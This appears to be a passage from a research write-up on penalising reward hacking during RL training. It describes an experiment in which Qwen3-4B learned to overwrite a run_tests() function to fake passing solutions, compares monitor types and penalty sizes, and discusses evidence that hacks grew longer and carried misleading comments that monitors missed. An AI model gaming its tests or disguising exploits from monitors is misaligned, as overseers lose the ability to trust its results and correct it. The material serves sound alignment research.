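One group of researchers built a programming task that let them measure exactly how much reward hacking a penalty prevents, which nobody can do in open-ended text. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 problems, and each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution. If the model wrote its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one. The researchers also had the complete tests, so they knew which solutions had passed without being correct.

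Before training, the model used or attempted this exploit in 0.09% of its responses. In ordinary training, it discovered the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses to test problems were false passes, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway.

The researchers then tried two responses to a flagged program. They either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or excluded the program from the update. They ran each combination of monitor and response three times.

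With a perfect monitor, penalising flagged outputs held the hacking rate at about 0%, and discarding them held it at 0.9%. Discarding removes the reward for a false pass but does not discourage related behaviour. Correct programs that also replaced the function still earned the full reward and became more common.

Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. The researchers made one by reversing 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts. With penalties based on it, the model learned the exploit in one of three runs. A probe of the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. A language model judge was right only about half the time, mainly because it flagged many legitimate programs. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and penalties based on it gave some protection. When the researchers instead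 discarded the programs it flagged, the model learned the exploit in two of three runs.

False alarms made the model worse at programming, and penalizing flagged outputs did more damage than discarding them. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). A team with a poor monitor therefore has to choose between more protection against reward hacking and better programming.

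The run that failed with the 90% accurate monitor shows how large a penalty needs to be. An honest wrong solution earned 0.5 for its format, and any program that passed earned 3.5. If the monitor catches a share $\rho$ of the hacks and the penalty is $P$, a hack earns $3.5-\rho P$ on average. To make hacking worse than an honest failure, developers need

$$3.5-\rho P < 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{3}{\rho}$$

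With $\rho=0.9$, the penalty has to exceed 3.33. The researchers had used 3, so the average hack earned 0.8, and training reinforced hacking on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have taken more reward from each honest program flagged by mistake. These figures are averages, and while hacks are rare, whether the monitor misses one early is a matter of chance, which may explain why runs with the same settings ended so differently.

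Discarding flagged programs also failed in some runs because the monitor flagged more than half of all programs, which left few for each update. A handful of missed hacks then made up most of the high-reward programs, and the exploit spread within a few steps.

### Patching the scorer instead

METR objects to this kind of penalty because it lowers the reward only for cheating that a monitor catches. Training may therefore teach the model to cheat more subtly instead of making it more honest. In the worst case, the model would also learn to leave incriminating plans out of its written reasoning, and reviewers would lose one of their best sources of evidence. The cheating that METR saw in 2025 was at least easy to recognise, because the models often described it openly.

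METR argued for using the monitor only to find exploits, then fixing the scoring function so that they no longer work, but did not test this alternative. Because the monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward, a model that cheats openly would gain no reward by disguising it. Training would still reward any exploit that the monitor misses.

The programming experiment gives some support to both sides. Good monitors prevented hacking for 200 steps, so penalties don't always lead to evasion. In the runs that did learn the exploit, however, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run with the language model judge, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much worse at checking long responses. In a run with the probe, the hacks it missed contained more comments, some of which misdescribed the code. The researchers call this evidence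 suggestive because it comes from very few runs. The model was also small, and because it did not reason before answering, the experiment can't test whether penalties lead a model to hide its reasoning.

The counselling penalties contain a similar hint. Five of the 20 concern explanations the client didn't ask for, and GLM 5.2 added these penalties at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The model being trained may have switched to kinds of unrequested explanation that the earlier penalties didn't cover, or the duplicate check may have missed repeats of the same complaint. Baldo and colleagues don't report which. If the penalties were duplicates, a response could lose points several times for one habit.

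As a baseline in the same programming experiment, the researchers also trained the model on the same problems with the loophole removed, and it hardly ever hacked. With the perfect monitor, both penalizing and discarding flagged outputs led to better programming than this baseline, and the researchers couldn't explain why. But the perfect monitor relied on the complete tests, and a team that has those can prevent the model from replacing them. With a realistic monitor, removing the loophole was the safer choice.

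A patch can make an exploit rare, as OpenAI's fixes did, but the model may still be able to use it. In Beigi and colleagues' run, hacks returned quickly once the researchers restored the flawed tests. It isn't known whether training with penalties would remove this ability more thoroughly.

Patching works best when there is a specific fault to correct, such as a test function that the model can replace or a solution left in a project's history. When a learned reward model overrates "Okay", there is no single line of code to fix. Retraining the reward model is the closest equivalent to a patch. In the counselling experiment, retraining didn't stop the hacking, but penalties greatly reduced the harm. The evidence so far therefore favours penalties for open-ended text, despite the risk that METR describes.

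If the penalised behaviour disappears, the model may have stopped cheating or may have found a version that the monitor misses. Developers can't tell which from the monitor alone, so they need another check. In the programming experiment, the complete tests could distinguish the two. In open-ended tasks, experts could read some of the highest-scoring responses that triggered no penalties, since any exploit the monitor misses still earns its full reward.
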